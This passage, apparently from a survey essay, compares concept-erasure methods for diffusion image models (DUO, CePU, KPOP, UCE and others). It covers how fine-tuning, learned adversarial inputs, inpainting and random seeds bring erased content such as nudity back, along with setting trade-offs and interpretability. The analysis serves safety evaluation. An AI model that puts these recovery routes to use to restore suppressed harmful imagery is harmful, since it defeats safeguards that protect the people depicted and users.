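where $\Delta_h$ is the rise in the rate of harmful images. With no change, this gives 0.5, so RECE's 0.980 would mean that fine-tuning made the model safer. If the rate is in percentage points, as the safety formula in the paper implies, the lowest score in that test, 0.149, corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 points. That hardly fits the "safety collapse" that Alam and colleagues describe. The formula may contain a misprint, but a higher score should still mean less drift, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

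For UCE and STEREO, this ranking contrasts sharply with the results from Lu and colleagues. UCE was the easiest method to defeat with a learned input but one of the hardest to undo accidentally through fine-tuning, while STEREO was nearly the reverse. DUO's good results against attacks are therefore no evidence that its edits would survive fine-tuning. DUO keeps the weights close to the original, but that doesn't necessarily make its edits fragile, since UCE also makes a fairly small change and lasted well.

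Very little training can bring back erased concepts. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) erased ten celebrities with MACE, and fine-tuning on 50 images brought back 16% of recognisable faces by its measure. In another example, a model with cars erased drew a car after fine-tuning, although the prompt asked only for an airplane.

### Whether the settings give control

Most of the available settings trade erasure off against preservation, so they don't let a developer control the two separately.

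| Setting | Erasure when raised | Preservation when raised |
|---|---|---|
| KPOP's λ | Much weaker | Slightly better |
| DUO's β | Weaker | Better |
| CePU's β | Weaker | Better |
| CePU's λ | Weaker | Better |
| Editing strength for CePU's pairs | Little change | Little change |

CePU has two settings, but Patel and colleagues found that both trade erasure against preservation in a similar way. DUO's penalty on pure noise seems to do the same, although Park and colleagues found that it improved preservation at similar levels of defence. Patel and colleagues also trained plain Diffusion-DPO, which lacks the penalty. On SD-Turbo, it left 60 nudity detections compared with DUO's 98, but DUO changed harmless images about half as much (LPIPS of 0.084 against 0.157).

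The direction of these effects is predictable, but their size is not. Patel and colleagues settled on λ = 100 for celebrities and λ = 10 for nudity, and DUO needs different values of β for nudity and violence. Even with all settings fixed, DUO's results varied widely between objects. A developer therefore has to try several values for each new target and measure the results, as with ESD's erasure strength.

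PPAA has a setting that is easier to understand than β. It limits how similar the target's edited keys and values can be to the originals, measured by cosine similarity, so a limit of 0.2 requires a larger change in every layer than 0.8. Like β, it only moves the model between stronger erasure and better preservation.

The choice of pairs gives a different kind of control, because it affects what the model learns to draw in place of the erased concept. The anchor has the same role in text-based methods. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu et al., 2025) found that using one neutral anchor for every target is a poor strategy. The results of its method, AGE, suggest that a well-chosen replacement can improve the trade-off itself, which β and λ can't do.

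This control is still imprecise. Nguyen and colleagues found that their Grumpy Cat pairs turned other cats into dogs. Ratings do not always improve erasure either, since with most erasure methods HFI's token left more exposed body parts than the plain word did. Xie and colleagues' word "controllable" is fair if it means that a developer can choose the direction of the edit and adjust its strength, but too generous if it means that the developer can predict how far the edit's effects will extend.

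### Reading the examples and reading the weights

Preference pairs have an advantage over a word such as "nudity" because anyone can inspect them and object before training begins. A reviewer could notice that DUO's pictures of blood, suffering and guns all show men, or that AlignGuard's list of harms includes "leftist". HFI's raters worked from written guidelines, which people can also read and dispute.

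Learned prompts are less readable. PromptGuard's tokens and HFI's token are lists of numbers, best understood by looking at the images they were learned from or at their effect on a model. KPOP's auxiliary prompt came to resemble "a nude person", which is informative, but its attention maps are weak evidence.

A readable specification doesn't show what changed in the weights. DUO's nudity pairs give little reason to expect that the stronger setting would alter pictures of women far more than pictures of men. AlignGuard's experts are clearly labeled, but the hate expert removed sexual content better than the sexual-content expert did. A LoRA keeps the edit in a separate file, so a researcher can switch it off and compare results, but can't tell from the weights in that file which ones suppress nudity and which ones change faces.

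Other erasure methods start from parts of the network that researchers have linked to a concept. ConceptPrune sets the neurons associated with the target concept to zero. SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal signals into many features, few of which are active at once. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also uses such features. In that paper's nudity tests, all three methods resisted adversarial prompts better than ESD and UCE did, and ConceptPrune was the most robust.

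These methods show more directly what changed, but not completely. On standard test prompts, the Concept Acupuncturist method sometimes removed the whole person, while adversarial prompts more often produced someone clothed. Knowing which features the method altered wasn't enough to predict that difference. Methods guided by prompts and preference pairs mostly don't even identify the altered features, so Xie and colleagues' term "interpretable" is accurate for the examples but unproven for the edited model.

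### When hiding a concept is enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that hiding a concept is enough when users have no direct access to the model, because what users can generate matters more than what the weights could produce. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep KPOP's key secret, add PromptGuard's tokens to every request and check each finished image. Most of the tests by Lu and colleagues need learned vectors, intermediate latents or control over the denoising, none of which users can supply through a text box.

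This is a strong argument for a service that accepts only typed prompts, but an erased concept can still reappear by chance. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested 200 nudity prompts and found that nudity came back in 4% to 25% of cases across four erasure methods, and that the starting noise affected the result. If each image had an independent 4% chance of showing nudity, a user who asked for 20 images would have a 56% chance of getting at least one that did. The service would still need to filter its output.

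Some services also let customers upload a picture and have the model fill in part of it, which supplies the kind of visual context that Lu and colleagues used. In their test, the CLIP similarity between the filled region and the target fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to between 22.7 and 26.9 for the edited ones, but most of the similarity remained.

Fine-tuning can also cause problems when customers use a model only through an interface. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) notes that many companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Alam and colleagues describe a provider that fine-tunes the model itself to suit a client. In their tests, CLIP scores held steady or rose and FID improved for all eleven methods after fine-tuning, so ordinary quality checks would not reveal the problem. A company can protect itself by repeating its safety tests after every update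 and withdrawing any model that fails.

A developer who releases the weights can no longer enforce a safety prompt, a separate LoRA or a filter. Users can remove these, search as long as they like for inputs that bring back the erased concept, or fine-tune the model on pictures of it. Li and colleagues write that no existing method of editing the weights, including their own, offers a general guarantee against this. If the developer later discovers a weakness, copies of the released model stay in circulation.

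Even complete removal wouldn't prevent retraining, since a model that had never seen a concept could learn it from pictures. It would, however, make retraining take more work. A useful test for released weights would compare how many images and training steps an edited model needs to regain the target with how many a model trained without the target needs to learn it. If the edited model needs far fewer, the edit left much of the concept in place.
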